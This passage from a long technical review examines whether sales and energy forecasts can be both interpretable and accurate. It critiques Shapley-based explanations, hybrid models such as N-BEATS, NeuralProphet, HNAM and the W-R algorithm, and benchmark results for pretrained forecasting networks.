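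With 20 past values and six sizes of change, this takes about 120 runs of the forecaster. ShapTime, which calculates Shapley values for segments of a series, would need 1,048,576 runs for the same level of detail.

Kreuzer and colleagues applied their method to seven forecasters and ten datasets. In 24 of 60 combinations, the forecast depended almost entirely on the latest value, and the average error was only about 4 percent lower than if that value had simply been repeated. In 12 others, the explanation showed a clear seasonal pattern, and the error was 58 percent lower. An analyst could use these explanations to spot a forecaster that doesn't account for seasonality. However, strongly seasonal data would produce both the pattern and the lower error, so the comparison doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful.

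Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that duplicate each other. Suppose a shop records promotions in both its till system and a marketing calendar, and the function adds 40 if either record shows one. When both show a promotion, removing one record changes nothing, so each appears useless. Shapley values give each record 20, its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. A record contributes 40 in the half of those orders where it comes before the other, and nothing in the rest.

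Zhao and colleagues used a deletion test to check whether this matters in practice. They ranked the inputs by importance on 24 stretches of data. On the next 24, they replaced the inputs with their averages, a tenth at a time, starting with the most important. If a ranking is faithful, the forecasts should get worse quickly. Rankings from Shapley values did better than those from changing one input at a time, across several datasets and kinds of forecaster. Their method may have had an advantage, because it removes inputs in the same way as the test when it calculates the shares.

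Researchers often test explanations under conditions that suit their own method. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) acknowledges this. Its method explains groups of variables over stretches of time, and its artificial test data contained patterns of exactly that form.

Kechyn used deletion tests on the neural forecaster for Corporación Favorita, comparing each ranking of the inputs by importance with a random order. Across 30 randomly chosen series, removing inputs by importance changed the forecast more than removing them at random, by an average of 0.217. When the inputs were restored step by step instead, the gap was 0.271. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the gaps varied greatly between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44, so for some products the ranking was probably no better than a random one.

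It is also unclear which explanation method these tests support. Kechyn recommends restoring groups of inputs in a fixed order, because SHAP-style shares for promotions fell to almost zero for products that were nearly always on promotion. But the test results varied with the random reference data that only the SHAP-style method uses, so Kechyn apparently ranked the inputs with the method he advises against for this purpose. The fixed-order method also has a weakness, because each group's share depends on its place in the order.

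Kechyn compared the importance of inputs on promotion days and other days for 40 series with a moderate number of promotions. The median ratio was 1.02, and only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. For a typical product, such an explanation would show a manager that the network hardly used the promotion data, which is useful to know before planning a campaign with the network.

### Past values that move together

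Sales on Monday and Tuesday are usually similar, but most explanation methods change one without the other. García-García and colleagues warn that this creates economic histories that could not occur, and that explanations of two consecutive forecasts can then differ sharply even if the model is stable.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests this with three small functions of two related past values. The first function ignores the older value and the second uses it. The third contains the older value, but in a term that is always zero for real data. By the paper's standard, the older value should get a score of zero for the first and third functions. The scores were:

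| Method | Ignores the older value | Uses the older value | Uses it in a term that is always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

No method met the standard for all three functions, including four based on gradients, which measure how sensitive a forecast is to tiny changes in each input. ShapTime's 1.27 is clearly an error because the function does not use that input value. TS-MULE's 0.01 also counts as a failure in the paper, though a number that small would hardly mislead anyone.

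It is less clear that the scores for the third function are wrong. Suppose a shop's inputs are last week's total sales and last week's daily average, and the forecast is

forecast = 2 × average − total ÷ 7

The total is always seven times the average, so this is the same as forecasting the average. If the average rises from 100 to 120, baseline Shapley values attribute 40 to the average and −20 to the total. A manager would find the −20 absurd, since higher total sales do not lower the forecast, but an engineer would want to know about it because the forecast will be wrong if the total arrives late or with an error.

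The most promising methods, according to the paper, replace a missing value with one that is plausible given the other inputs. This is close to the conditional convention, which is NP-hard to calculate exactly even for a single tree. Analysts must therefore choose between exact shares based partly on days that could not occur and realistic shares that they can usually only estimate.

García-García and colleagues describe a compromise called Vector SHAP, which treats all past values of one variable as a single feature. For the weather forecasts with 14 measurements, this reduces the number of sets from 2^336 to 16,384, and the program no longer combines one hour's real temperature with an average temperature for the next. But Vector SHAP can't show which hours mattered, and it doesn't help with variables that move together, such as a discount and an advertising campaign that always run at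 the same time.

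## Whether a readable final sum makes a hybrid readable

SHAP and similar methods divide up a forecast after a function has produced it. Hybrid forecasters first produce components with meaningful names, such as a baseline and a promotion effect, and then add them up to get the forecast. Sun and colleagues count such a forecast as interpretable even when neural networks produce the components, because they judge only the final sum.

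A readable final sum does not seem enough to make a hybrid readable. A manager at the invented shop who reads "baseline 120, promotion 80" can check that the sum is 200, but the manager needs to know whether the promotion really adds 80, which the sum doesn't show. That depends on what restricts each component, and hybrids differ a lot in this.

### N-BEATS: a trend and a season from networks

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a forecaster entirely from neural networks, with an interpretable version that splits each forecast into a trend and a season. The trend network takes in the recent history of a series and calculates three or four coefficients for a curve such as

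trend = a + b × t + c × t²

where t goes from 0 at the start of the forecast period to almost 1 at the end. Since the network controls only the coefficients, the trend has to be a smooth curve. The network also estimates how much of the recent history follows its trend, and the program subtracts this before passing the history to the seasonal network. The seasonal network sets the sizes of a fixed list of sine and cosine waves, which together form the season.

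Oreshkin and colleagues plotted the components for six series. In an unrestricted version of the forecaster, either component could contain a trend, a seasonal pattern or both. In the interpretable version, the trend component moved slowly and the seasonal component repeated regularly, as their names suggest.

The trend is strictly restricted, but the season is restricted only weakly. Each of its waves must fit a whole number of times into the forecast period, whatever the calendar. For monthly data from M4, a large forecasting competition, that period was 18 months, so the waves last 18, 9, 6 months and so on, but none lasts 12. Together the waves can add up to almost any path over those 18 months, including a steady rise of one unit a month, which they reproduce with an error of half a unit. Part of a series' growth could end up in the season. Subtracting the trend from the history first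 probably discourages this, but only the total forecast is scored in training. Both components also include a constant, so a trend of 100 with a season of 20 gives the same forecast as a trend of 110 with a season of 10.

The published accuracy figures come from the median forecast of 180 networks, which causes another problem for readers. Suppose there were only three:

| Network | Trend | Season | Forecast |
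|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| B | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| C | 130 | 5 | 135 |
| Median | 120 | 30 | 140 |

The median trend and the median season add up to 150, but the median forecast is 140. A company could average the networks instead, because the average trend and the average season do add up to the average forecast, but that forecaster would not be the one tested.

*Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) adds a third component for outside influences and applies the method to electricity prices.

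### NeuralProphet: six components, some of them networks

Triebe, Hewamalage and colleagues (2021), in *NeuralProphet*, extended Prophet's sum to six components:

forecast = trend + season + events + planned features + recent sales + other recent data

Planned features are those the forecaster knows in advance, such as next week's prices. The forecaster knows other recent data, such as web traffic, only up to today.

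NeuralProphet can be almost entirely a structural model. By default it uses only the trend and season, which have the same forms as in Prophet. Each event and each planned feature has a single coefficient. Only the two components based on recent data can contain hidden layers (layers of ReLU units between a network's inputs and outputs). Without hidden layers, these components are weighted sums of past values.

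Adding hidden layers makes the recent-sales component harder to read. In a weighted sum, last Saturday's sales of 200 with a coefficient of 0.1 contribute 20 to the forecast. With hidden layers, Triebe and colleagues can only estimate last Saturday's importance across all forecasts, by adding up the sizes of its weights in the first layer. They acknowledge that this gives up some interpretability. Hidden layers don't change how the model is classified under Sun and colleagues' definition, because the final sum is the same with or without them.

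Triebe and colleagues also tested NeuralProphet on artificial series built from known components, so they could compare each component of the forecast with the truth. Few developers of hybrids attempt this. In series without components based on recent data, NeuralProphet recovered the monthly season, the events and the planned features almost perfectly. It did much worse on the yearly season, which they attributed to the limited number of full years in the data. But each series covered 6,000 days, more than 16 years, and few shops have records that long.

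The recent-sales component was not significantly more accurate than a constant guess of zero. Triebe and colleagues explain that NeuralProphet calculates this component from total past sales, whereas the artificial series contained a separate process for it. They add that the distinction hardly matters in real applications. That is reasonable for someone who only uses the total, but the distinction matters to a manager who reads the components. If yesterday's promotion raised sales by 40 units and yesterday's sales have a coefficient of 0.5, then 20 units of today's forecast appear under "recent sales", although the promotion caused them.

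### HNAM: coefficients that change every day

*Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* introduces HNAM, a forecaster modelled on how managers are thought to reason: they start from a usual level and add or subtract the effects of known events. Its formula is

forecast = level + coefficient × weekend + coefficient × promotion + …

HNAM's networks calculate a new level and new coefficients for each day. The user lists the features in order, and a feature's coefficient can depend only on that feature and the ones before it. For a promoted Saturday at the shop, HNAM always assigns the 40 extra sales from the combination to the later feature, so the promotion effect is 80 if promotions come after weekends in the list and 40 if they come before. This is a convention, but the manager can know it in advance. HNAM's components add up even though the promotion effect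 depends on the kind of day, which undermines Sun and colleagues' objection that plain addition assumes the components are independent of each other.

Multiplying each coefficient by its feature guarantees that the forecast includes no promotion effect on a day without a promotion. This makes the forecast easier to read but can make it less accurate. In one example from Corporación Favorita, sales stayed high on a day that fell between promoted days but had no recorded promotion. A less restricted network predicted this, but HNAM could not count the high sales as a promotion effect because it multiplies the promotion coefficient by zero on such days.

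HNAM's components can still be wrong. The network for the level receives past sales and each day's position in time, so it could learn that every seventh day is busy and include part of the weekend effect in the level. The paper warns that if a shop raised prices whenever it expected high demand, HNAM may calculate that higher prices increase sales.

The paper concedes that nobody can trace the calculations inside HNAM's networks, but points out that people also give simple explanations without knowing what happens in their brains. The comparison is fair, but a colleague's simple explanation can be wrong, and a sensible manager would check it before basing a campaign on it.

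### The W-R algorithm

Sun and colleagues go a step further with their own method, the W-R algorithm, named after its weights and residual:

forecast = sum of (weight × component) + residual

The algorithm begins with preliminary components, which at JD.com are baseline sales and the separate effects of promotions and shopping festivals. XGBoost determines how several simple forecasts, such as moving averages and exponential smoothing, are combined into the baseline. For promotions, boosted trees first remove the influence of the date, the promotion type and other features, and a linear regression then estimates how sales respond to price. The festival effect is a percentage of the baseline, taken from earlier festivals of the same rank.

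A neural network called MQ-CNN then processes the sales history, the features and the preliminary components to produce the residual. A further step converts the network's output into positive shares that add up to one, and turns each share into a weight:

weight = α × share + 1 − α ÷ N

N is the number of components and α is a setting the forecaster chooses. With three components, α = 1 and shares of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the weights are about 0.87, 1.17 and 0.97. The weights always add up to N, which is 3 here, and with this N and α each stays between 0.67 and 1.67. If α is 0, every weight is 1 and the forecast is the plain sum of the components plus the residual.

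Sun and colleagues argue that the weighted sum is as readable as an unweighted one, because the weighted components "can be considered as new estimates" of the originals. If the baseline is 120 and its weight is 1.1, the manager can read the baseline as 132. The arithmetic is right, and anyone who accepts a component produced by a network has no good reason to reject one that a network has adjusted. But the argument assumes that 132 is still an estimate of the baseline, rather than a number that helps make the total accurate.

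### More accurate totals

Sun and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16,973 products from one JD.com distribution centre, using 72 days of history to forecast the next 24 days between June and September 2021. They also forecast the electricity use of 370 clients about a month ahead, using the trend and season from STL as the preliminary components.

Their main measure, P50 quantile loss, compares the total forecast for the whole period with the actual total, so errors on different days can cancel out. A loss of 0.20 means that the totals were off by 40 percent of the forecast volume. The results were:

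| Method | JD.com sales | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of components | 0.2193 | 0.1186 |
| Plain sum plus residual (α = 0) | 0.2089 | 0.0464 |
| W-R algorithm (α = 1) | 0.2001 | 0.0261 |
| MQ-CNN alone | 0.2324 | 0.0364 |
| DeepAR, a recurrent network | 0.2610 | 0.0710 |
| N-BEATS | 0.3017 | 0.0698 |

On both datasets, the algorithm was more accurate than its components alone or its network alone, which is good evidence that combining the two is useful. Its loss was about 9 percent lower than the plain sum's on the JD.com data and 78 percent lower on the electricity data, but STL was a weak baseline for electricity. Compared with MQ-CNN, the loss on the electricity data was 28 percent lower.

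The benchmarks included no tree ensemble, although boosted trees helped to produce JD.com's components. The tests therefore can't show whether a partly interpretable function would have done as well.

The results also depended on α. Sun and colleagues tried five values on each dataset, and the headline figures are the best of the five. For electricity, the hybrid beat MQ-CNN alone at only two of the five values.

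In their own results for α = 0, adding the residual without changing the weights already produced slightly more than half of the improvement at JD.com and 78 percent of it for electricity. This suggests that most of the improvement at JD.com did not come from the weights, although they infer that it did because the residuals there were small.

### A perfect total from worse components

None of these results show that the components became more accurate, since the records contain only totals. Suppose the shop sells 200 on a promoted day, of which 110 are baseline sales and 90 come from the promotion. The preliminary estimates are 120 and 40, which add up to 160. With two components, Sun and colleagues prove that the best weight for the larger one is

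weight = (actual sales − 2 × smaller component) ÷ (larger component − smaller component)

which is (200 − 80) ÷ (120 − 40) = 1.5. The smaller component gets the rest of the total weight of 2:

| | True value | First estimate | Weight | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 110 | 120 | 1.5 | 180 |
| Promotion | 90 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | | 200 |

The total is now exactly right, but both components are further from the truth. The error in the baseline has grown from 10 to 70 and the error in the promotion effect from 50 to 70. A manager who trusted the new figures might cancel a promotion that brings in 90 sales because it seems to bring in 20. These weights are not extreme, since α = 1 allows any weight from 0.5 to 1.5 when there are two components.

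The problem is that the weights must add up to 2, so the algorithm can raise the forecast only by moving weight from the smaller component to the larger one, even if the smaller one was too low. Weights of 0.92 and 2.25 would give the true components, but they add up to 3.17.

### When the weights help

Sun and colleagues work out when the best weights improve the estimates of both components in a two-component sum. One estimate must be too high and the other too low, the total must be wrong in the same direction as the larger component, and the correction must not overshoot. For example, if the estimates are 120 and 60 and the true values are 140 and 50, the best weights are 1.17 and 0.83, which make both components exactly right.

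In the shop's case, the larger component was too high but the total was too low. By their general rule for a single component, a weight between 0.83 and 1 would improve the baseline, and a weight between 1 and 3.5 would improve the promotion. Weights of 0.9 and 1.1 meet both conditions and add up to 2. They give components of 108 and 44, which are closer to the truth, but the total falls to 152. Any other weights that add up to 2 and improve both components also make the total worse, so training for an accurate total would avoid them.

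Sun and colleagues prove that with more than two components, infinitely many sets of weights fit the total equally well. Suppose the estimates are 100 for the baseline, 40 for the promotion and 20 for a festival, and actual sales are 180. Weights of 1.25, 1 and 0.75 give components of 125, 40 and 15, while weights of 1.3, 0.8 and 0.9 give 130, 32 and 18. Both sets add up to 180. Even within the range that α = 1 allows, the promotion effect could be anything from about 27 to 44.

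In practice, the network has to set the weights before it has the actual sales, so it can't fit them to each day's result. It learns from thousands of products, and it may learn a sensible correction if the preliminary estimates are consistently wrong in a way the weights can fix. Sun and colleagues conjecture that all the components are more likely to improve when the plain sum is already close to actual sales and the weights stay fairly near 1. They consider the conjecture supported because a moderate α gave the most accurate totals. But in the shop example the total is perfect and the components get worse, so accurate totals don't show that the components improved.

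They also find the learned weights plausible. At JD.com, the algorithm reduced the baseline and festival effects and usually increased the promotion effect. The baseline may have included small promotions the company had failed to remove, and the festival estimate may have included promotions that ran at the same time. Both explanations make sense, but the three weights must add up to 3, so the promotion weight has to be above 1 whenever the other two are below 1. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the first stage had underestimated promotions.

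### A residual can contain the whole forecast

The residual is a more basic problem, because the algorithm does not limit its size. Take any black box and any components, set all the weights to 1, and define

residual = black-box forecast − sum of components

The sum now equals the black-box forecast exactly. If the black box forecasts 200, the shop could report a baseline of 120, a promotion effect of 40 and a residual of 40. It could also report 10, 5 and 185. The formula is equally short in both cases, but the second explains almost nothing because 185 of the 200 is in the residual.

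Such a forecast is probably not interpretable by Sun and colleagues' own definition, which requires every input to the final formula to have a specific meaning. The residual means only "whatever the other components leave out". Linear regressions also have residuals, but those are the differences between the forecast and actual sales. The W-R residual is part of the forecast, so it affects how much stock a company orders.

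In the JD.com test, the residuals were mostly between 0 and 2, small compared with the other components. In the electricity test they averaged 39,290.41, which leaves a large amount of electricity in the forecasts unexplained. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the trend and season did not explain the whole series and suggest looking for further components, such as the price of electricity.

### Restricting the network's share

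One remedy is to penalise the residual during training, so that it accounts only for what the named components can't explain. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2020) does this for physical systems such as a swinging pendulum, using known equations to explain as much of the data as possible and a network to explain the rest. In its experiments, this approach also identified the correct physical parameters.

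A forecaster could do the same with sales, or at least print the size of the residual next to each forecast. However, a small residual does not show that the components are correct. The shop's components of 180 and 20 are wrong even though they leave no residual.

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in models that add a linear formula to a neural network. If both parts receive the promotion feature, either can account for its effect. *deepregression* (2021) illustrates this with artificial data in which the true coefficient is 2. The linear formula might contain 0.5 and the network the other 1.5, without changing the forecasts. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that the linear part becomes unique if the program removes from the network's part everything a linear formula with the same features could express.

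Doing this during training can slow it down and make forecasts worse. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, therefore does it afterwards. Suppose the shop's formula is 100 + 15 × promotion, and the network adds an average of 5 on ordinary days and 30 on promoted days. A regression on the network's part gives 5 + 25 × promotion. Moving this into the formula gives

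forecast = 105 + 40 × promotion + what remains of the network

The remainder now averages zero on both kinds of day, and no forecast has changed.

This removes the arbitrary division between formula and network, but it works for any black box. The new coefficients are those that a least-squares regression on the model's own forecasts would give. The manager can learn a good deal from the formula if the remainder is small, but the forecast is still mostly a black box if the remainder is large. As in any regression, the coefficient may also differ from the true effect of a promotion, for example if the shop promotes only on paydays.

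The weights need restrictions too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, call a weighted sum "no more interpretable than" an ordinary deep network if a network can change the weights without limit. Suppose a forecaster reports the effect of a discount as 40 × discount when the discount is 1, but the coefficient follows the formula 60 − 20 × discount. Raising the discount to 1.1 would then add about 2 sales, not the 4 that a manager would expect from the coefficient. HNAM's price coefficient can change with the price in this way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty that keeps each coefficient close to the actual rate at which the forecast changes with its input.

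### Checking the components

Restrictions make components more stable, but someone still has to check whether the components are right. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) warns that, without explicit constraints, the intermediate values in a network may reflect accidental correlations and give inconsistent interpretations. Retraining the network can reveal some of these problems. Sun and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the errors. Comparing the promotion components from those ten runs would take almost no extra work. If the estimate for the same product and day ranged from 20 to 90 across runs, the manager would know not to rely on it.

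Even if all ten runs agreed, the estimate could be wrong, since they could all make the same mistake. Artificial data with known components, like the series that Triebe and colleagues used, provides a stronger test because it can expose errors in the components even when the total is accurate. However, artificial customers may behave more simply than real ones.

The best check is an experiment in which a retailer chooses at random which stores run a promotion, then compares the difference in sales between the two groups with the promotion component of the forecast. If stores with the promotion sold about 90 more units on average and the component was 20, the component would be wrong, however accurate the total. Such experiments cost money because some stores miss a promotion that might have been profitable, but a retailer could test only a sample of products before using the components to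 plan its promotions.

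## Whether readability costs accuracy

Companies use forecasts that nobody can read mainly because they expect them to be more accurate. Sun and colleagues agree that this is usually so, describing classical methods as readable but not very accurate and machine learning as the opposite. They conclude only that the conflict between readability and accuracy is "not always inevitable". Even this conclusion depends on their definition of readability, which counts a sum as readable when a network calculated its parts.

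Rudin argues that a readable model doesn't have to be less accurate. She holds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful, like prices and promotions, and analysts have prepared the data properly. A readable model also helps them prepare it, because they can see what the model gets wrong. Rudin adds that many functions usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible, but there may be no such simple function for a particular company's sales, or analysts may be unable to find it.

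### The M4 and M5 competitions

Forecasters have long tested such claims in open competitions, and Spyros Makridakis organises the best known of these. Entrants in the 2018 competition, M4, forecast 100,000 series, each from its own past. The main simple benchmark was an average of three versions of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network. Its error was nearly 10 percent lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up, FFORMA, uses XGBoost to set the weights for averaging several standard methods. JD.com later used FFORMA to forecast baseline sales for the W-R algorithm. All six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than the benchmark.

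In 2019 Oreshkin and colleagues reported that N-BEATS, a pure neural network, had an error 3 percent lower than that of Smyl's model on the same series. The interpretable version, which had to use named components, was about as accurate as the unrestricted one.

Tree ensembles won the 2020 competition, M5, in which entrants forecast Walmart's unit sales given past sales, prices and a calendar of events. The winning entry averaged several LightGBM models, and its error was about 22 percent below that of the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing. Most of the other top entries also used boosted trees, as Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) point out in *$t_0$*.

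Part of the trees' 22 percent advantage in M5 may come from extra information rather than from the kind of function. The smoothing benchmark used only past sales and treated each series separately, while the trees could use prices and learn from thousands of products at once. The M5 result therefore doesn't show that trees forecast better than readable formulas in general.

### Pretrained forecasters in 2026

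Pretrained networks are now clearly more accurate than standard statistical methods on public benchmarks. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compared 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks from seven fields, including energy, retail and health. They measured how far each model reduced the error of a seasonal repeat, which forecasts next Saturday's sales by copying last Saturday's. Some of their results are:

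| Forecaster | Kind | Error reduction, single-number forecasts | Error reduction, forecasts of a range | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained network | 35.5% | 47.3% | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained network | 30.2% | 42.2% | 1.9 |
| TiRex | Pretrained network | 30.0% | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 23.7% | 23.0% | 29.5 |
| TFT | Network trained for each task | 20.5% | 32.2% | 828.8 |
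| Statistical ensemble | Combination of simple models | 16.4% | 20.7% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal repeat | One-line rule | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |

For single-number forecasts, Chronos-2's error was about 15 percent lower than CatBoost's and 23 percent lower than the statistical ensemble's. Several members of the team also built Chronos-2. To check whether its lead depended on a few tasks, the team drew 1,000 random samples from the 100 tasks, with repeats, and found that the lead over the other models was statistically significant.

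CatBoost's accuracy did not consistently fall between that of the networks and that of the statistical methods. For forecasts of a range, its average error was slightly lower than the statistical ensemble's, but it beat a randomly chosen rival on only 34 percent of tasks, compared with 46 percent for the ensemble. A company that moves from exponential smoothing to boosted trees may therefore get a less readable model and worse forecasts.

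Accuracy depends on the inputs as well as the kind of function. On the 42 tasks with features that change over time, such as promotions or the weather, Chronos-2 reduced the error by 47.0 percent with those features and by 40.9 percent without them, so its remaining error was about 10 percent lower with them. The features can't explain the whole lead of pretrained networks, because TiRex ignores them and its error was still 16 percent lower than the statistical ensemble's. However, the published list of models includes no regression or additive formula designed to use promotions and prices, so the benchmark compares the best networks with readable methods that are not well suited to retail.

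*GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced another popular benchmark, with 97 tasks. Meyer and colleagues, whose company develops its own forecasters, published a comparison of pretrained models on it in September 2026. Google's TimesFM-3.0 came first. Its error on single-number forecasts was 33 percent lower than the seasonal repeat's, compared with about 30 percent lower for both Chronos-2 and the largest version of Toto 2.0. Meyer and colleagues say that pretrained models systematically beat traditional statistical systems on the public leaderboards, but they give no scores for those systems.

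Much of the gain doesn't require an enormous network. Moirai-2.0 reduced the error by 27 percent with 11.4 million parameters, while the largest Toto 2.0 reduced it by 30 percent with 2.45 billion, though people can't read either network.

### Test data in the training data

Pretrained networks may have an unfair advantage on public benchmarks because their training data may include some of the same data, a problem called leakage. Leakage can't help exponential smoothing in the same way, since forecasters fit that method anew to each series' past values.

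*GIFT-Eval* reports leakage in the TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai versions available in 2024, whose training data partly overlapped with its test data. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap, which they did for 10 percent of the tasks for TimesFM-2.5, 28 percent for Moirai-2.0 and none for Chronos-2. For the affected tasks, Shchur and colleagues replace a model's result with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older network with no reported overlap. As a check, they left out Moirai-2.0 and removed the ten tasks affected for any other model, and the ranking of the remaining models did not change.

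Direct leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the networks' lead on fev-bench, provided that the developers' reports are complete. Leakage can also be indirect. For example, a network trained on one retailer's sales from 2020 has an advantage in "forecasting" another retailer's sales for the same months, because its training data already reflect the pandemic's effect on shopping. Its developer could still truthfully report no overlap. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) investigates indirect leakage in an experiment.

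*TS-Arena* (2025) points out that measuring how much leakage inflates GIFT-Eval scores requires a model known to be free of it. It proposes a platform where developers register their forecasts before the outcomes exist, which prevents leakage because no one can train on future outcomes. However, Shchur and colleagues note that developers may wait months to find out whether a change to their model helped.

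### A readable model for Norwegian electricity

General benchmarks rarely include the best readable models, so smaller studies can be more informative about how much accuracy is lost by using one. *Exploring the Interpretability of Forecasting Models for Energy Balancing Market* (Våle, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares XGBoost with an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Both use boosting, but the EBM in this study adds up one curve per feature, like an ensemble of one-split trees, so an analyst can see, for example, how the price forecast rises with heating demand.

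Norway's grid operator pays power producers to raise or lower their output at short notice when supply and demand do not match. Våle and colleagues forecast the price of this service eight hours ahead, for both directions in each of the country's five price zones. Their data ran from January 2021 to March 2025, and both models used the same kinds of features, such as the spot price and expected hydropower production. The spot price is the ordinary electricity price, which the market sets a day ahead. Averaging the errors over the ten combinations of zone and direction gives:

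| Method | Average error, all test periods | Average error, periods when the price differed from the spot price |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| XGBoost | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| EBM | 7.7 | 12.0 |
| EBM plus XGBoost correction | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The EBM was less accurate than XGBoost in nine of the ten cases, and its average error was 24 percent higher. In four cases it did worse than repeating the last price. Våle and colleagues conclude that the two models are about equally accurate, which overstates the EBM's accuracy. The models are within about 3 percent of each other on a measure based on squared errors, but a few extreme prices have a large influence on that measure, and neither model predicted those prices well.

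The second column of errors shows where the EBM fell behind. When the price differed from the spot price, the two models were almost equally accurate, so nearly all of the gap came from periods when the two prices were the same. These made up between 57 and 79 percent of the test periods, depending on the zone and direction. In all of them, this rule would have been exactly right:

forecast = spot price

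Våle and colleagues did not include the rule in their comparison. It is easier to read than either model and might have been more accurate than both. Their results show that this EBM was less accurate than XGBoost, but not that every readable forecast would have been.

Accuracy can differ greatly between readable models. Billa and colleagues tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets in which the task was to predict a number. EBMs did best, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, while ordinary linear regression was among the worst. A researcher who uses linear regression to represent all readable models will therefore often overestimate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model. This study can't be used to measure that loss, because it included no black boxes. It also used ordinary tables of data, not problems in which past data must predict the future.

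Billa and colleagues also found that readability can add computing time. The more flexible readable methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as simpler ones. Searching for the smallest accurate decision tree took about a hundred times as long as growing an ordinary tree. The extra time may hardly matter for a company with a few hundred products, but it could be expensive for one that retrains its forecasts for millions of products.

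### JD.com's move to larger networks

JD.com's later choices might suggest that readable forecasts are less accurate. In 2022, Sun and colleagues wrote that the company had added the W-R algorithm to its forecasting system. Two years later it moved to the transformer TimeHF, and Qi and colleagues reported a 33.21 percent gain in accuracy.

However, they do not explain how they measured this gain. In an offline test on more than 30,000 products, which they describe in more detail, the improvement was 14.77 percent. They define accuracy as

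accuracy = 1 − |actual total − forecast total| ÷ actual total

so a forecast of 80 units when customers buy 100 has an accuracy of 80 percent. The improvements are relative. If the 33.21 percent uses the same measure, the old accuracy must have been below about 75 percent, because the new one can't exceed 100. For instance, a rise from 60 to 80 percent would be a relative gain of about 33 percent and would halve the error.

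It is also unclear whether TimeHF replaced the W-R algorithm. Qi and colleagues describe the online system in their offline test as a combination of machine-learning methods, such as XGBoost, and deep-learning models. They don't mention the W-R algorithm, which could have been part of that combination, or JD.com could have stopped using it earlier. Since the online system was mostly opaque, the gain doesn't show that TimeHF beat a readable one.

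Readable models helped to train TimeHF. JD.com's specialists built small interpretable models for particular kinds of products, and the team used forecasts that reflected this expertise as examples of good predictions. With the 300-million-parameter version, training on these examples raised the improvement from 10.98 to 14.77 percent, and from 9.46 to 29.51 percent for products that sell only occasionally. These gains suggest that the large network had not already learned everything the specialists knew.

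Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TimeHF 2.0*, described a successor that also takes written instructions. A planner can write that a campaign will build up from the fourth day and peak between the ninth and fifteenth, and the network adjusts its forecast. The team ran it alongside other forecasters on 200,000 products from January to September 2026. The improvements over JD.com's original deep-learning system were:

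| Model | National daily sales | Regional daily sales |
|---|---|---|
| TimeHF 1.0 | 13.84% | 12.02% |
| TimeHF 2.0 | 18.25% | 19.44% |
| TimeHF 2.0 without written instructions | Not reported | 18.02% |

This comparison also includes no readable model. The gain for the first TimeHF is much smaller than the 33.21 percent reported earlier, although the products, the period and probably the older system were different.

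TimeHF 2.0 doesn't explain its forecasts. Han and colleagues say that its attention patterns and other internal signals can help engineers diagnose problems but do not faithfully explain why a forecast changed. They leave explanations to TimeHF 3.0, which is still only a research direction. A planner can still compare forecasts for two versions of a campaign, which shows how the network responds to the text but not whether customers would respond the same way.

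### When a short formula is enough

Limiting a retailer to readable functions can't improve the best possible forecast, because a retailer free to use any function could still choose a readable one. In practice, however, a training algorithm with limited data doesn't find the best possible function, and a simple formula can be more accurate than a black box because it has fewer numbers to estimate.

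Suppose the invented shop's sales vary by chance around their usual levels, with a standard deviation of 40. The forecaster has the same number of records for each of the four kinds of day and fits the regression with or without the interaction term. The typical error in the estimated usual level is:

| Records of each kind of day | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
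| 2 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 4.0 |

With one or two records of each kind, the shorter formula is more accurate even though it is wrong about promotions. With more records, the chance errors shrink, but the shorter formula's error can't fall below 10 because it misses by that much on every kind of day. The same reasoning applies to a regression and a network trained on one shop's records, except that the network usually has many more parameters and needs far more data.

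Pretrained networks weaken this argument. Their developers have already set the parameters using billions of observations from other series, so a new product's short history doesn't have to be enough to train the network. But those other series have to be relevant. On newly launched products, the first version of TimeHF was 0.84 percent less accurate than JD.com's existing system before the team adapted it to the company's products, and only 3.99 percent more accurate afterwards.

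Readable formulas also do well when the pattern is regular. Qi and colleagues observe that small models can capture most of the patterns in public forecasting datasets, which are often very regular. If a shop sells about 20 more units every Saturday, exponential smoothing will find this pattern as reliably as a transformer. Billa and colleagues found that all their methods performed about equally well when a single feature was closely related to the outcome. The Norwegian spot price may be such a feature much of the time.

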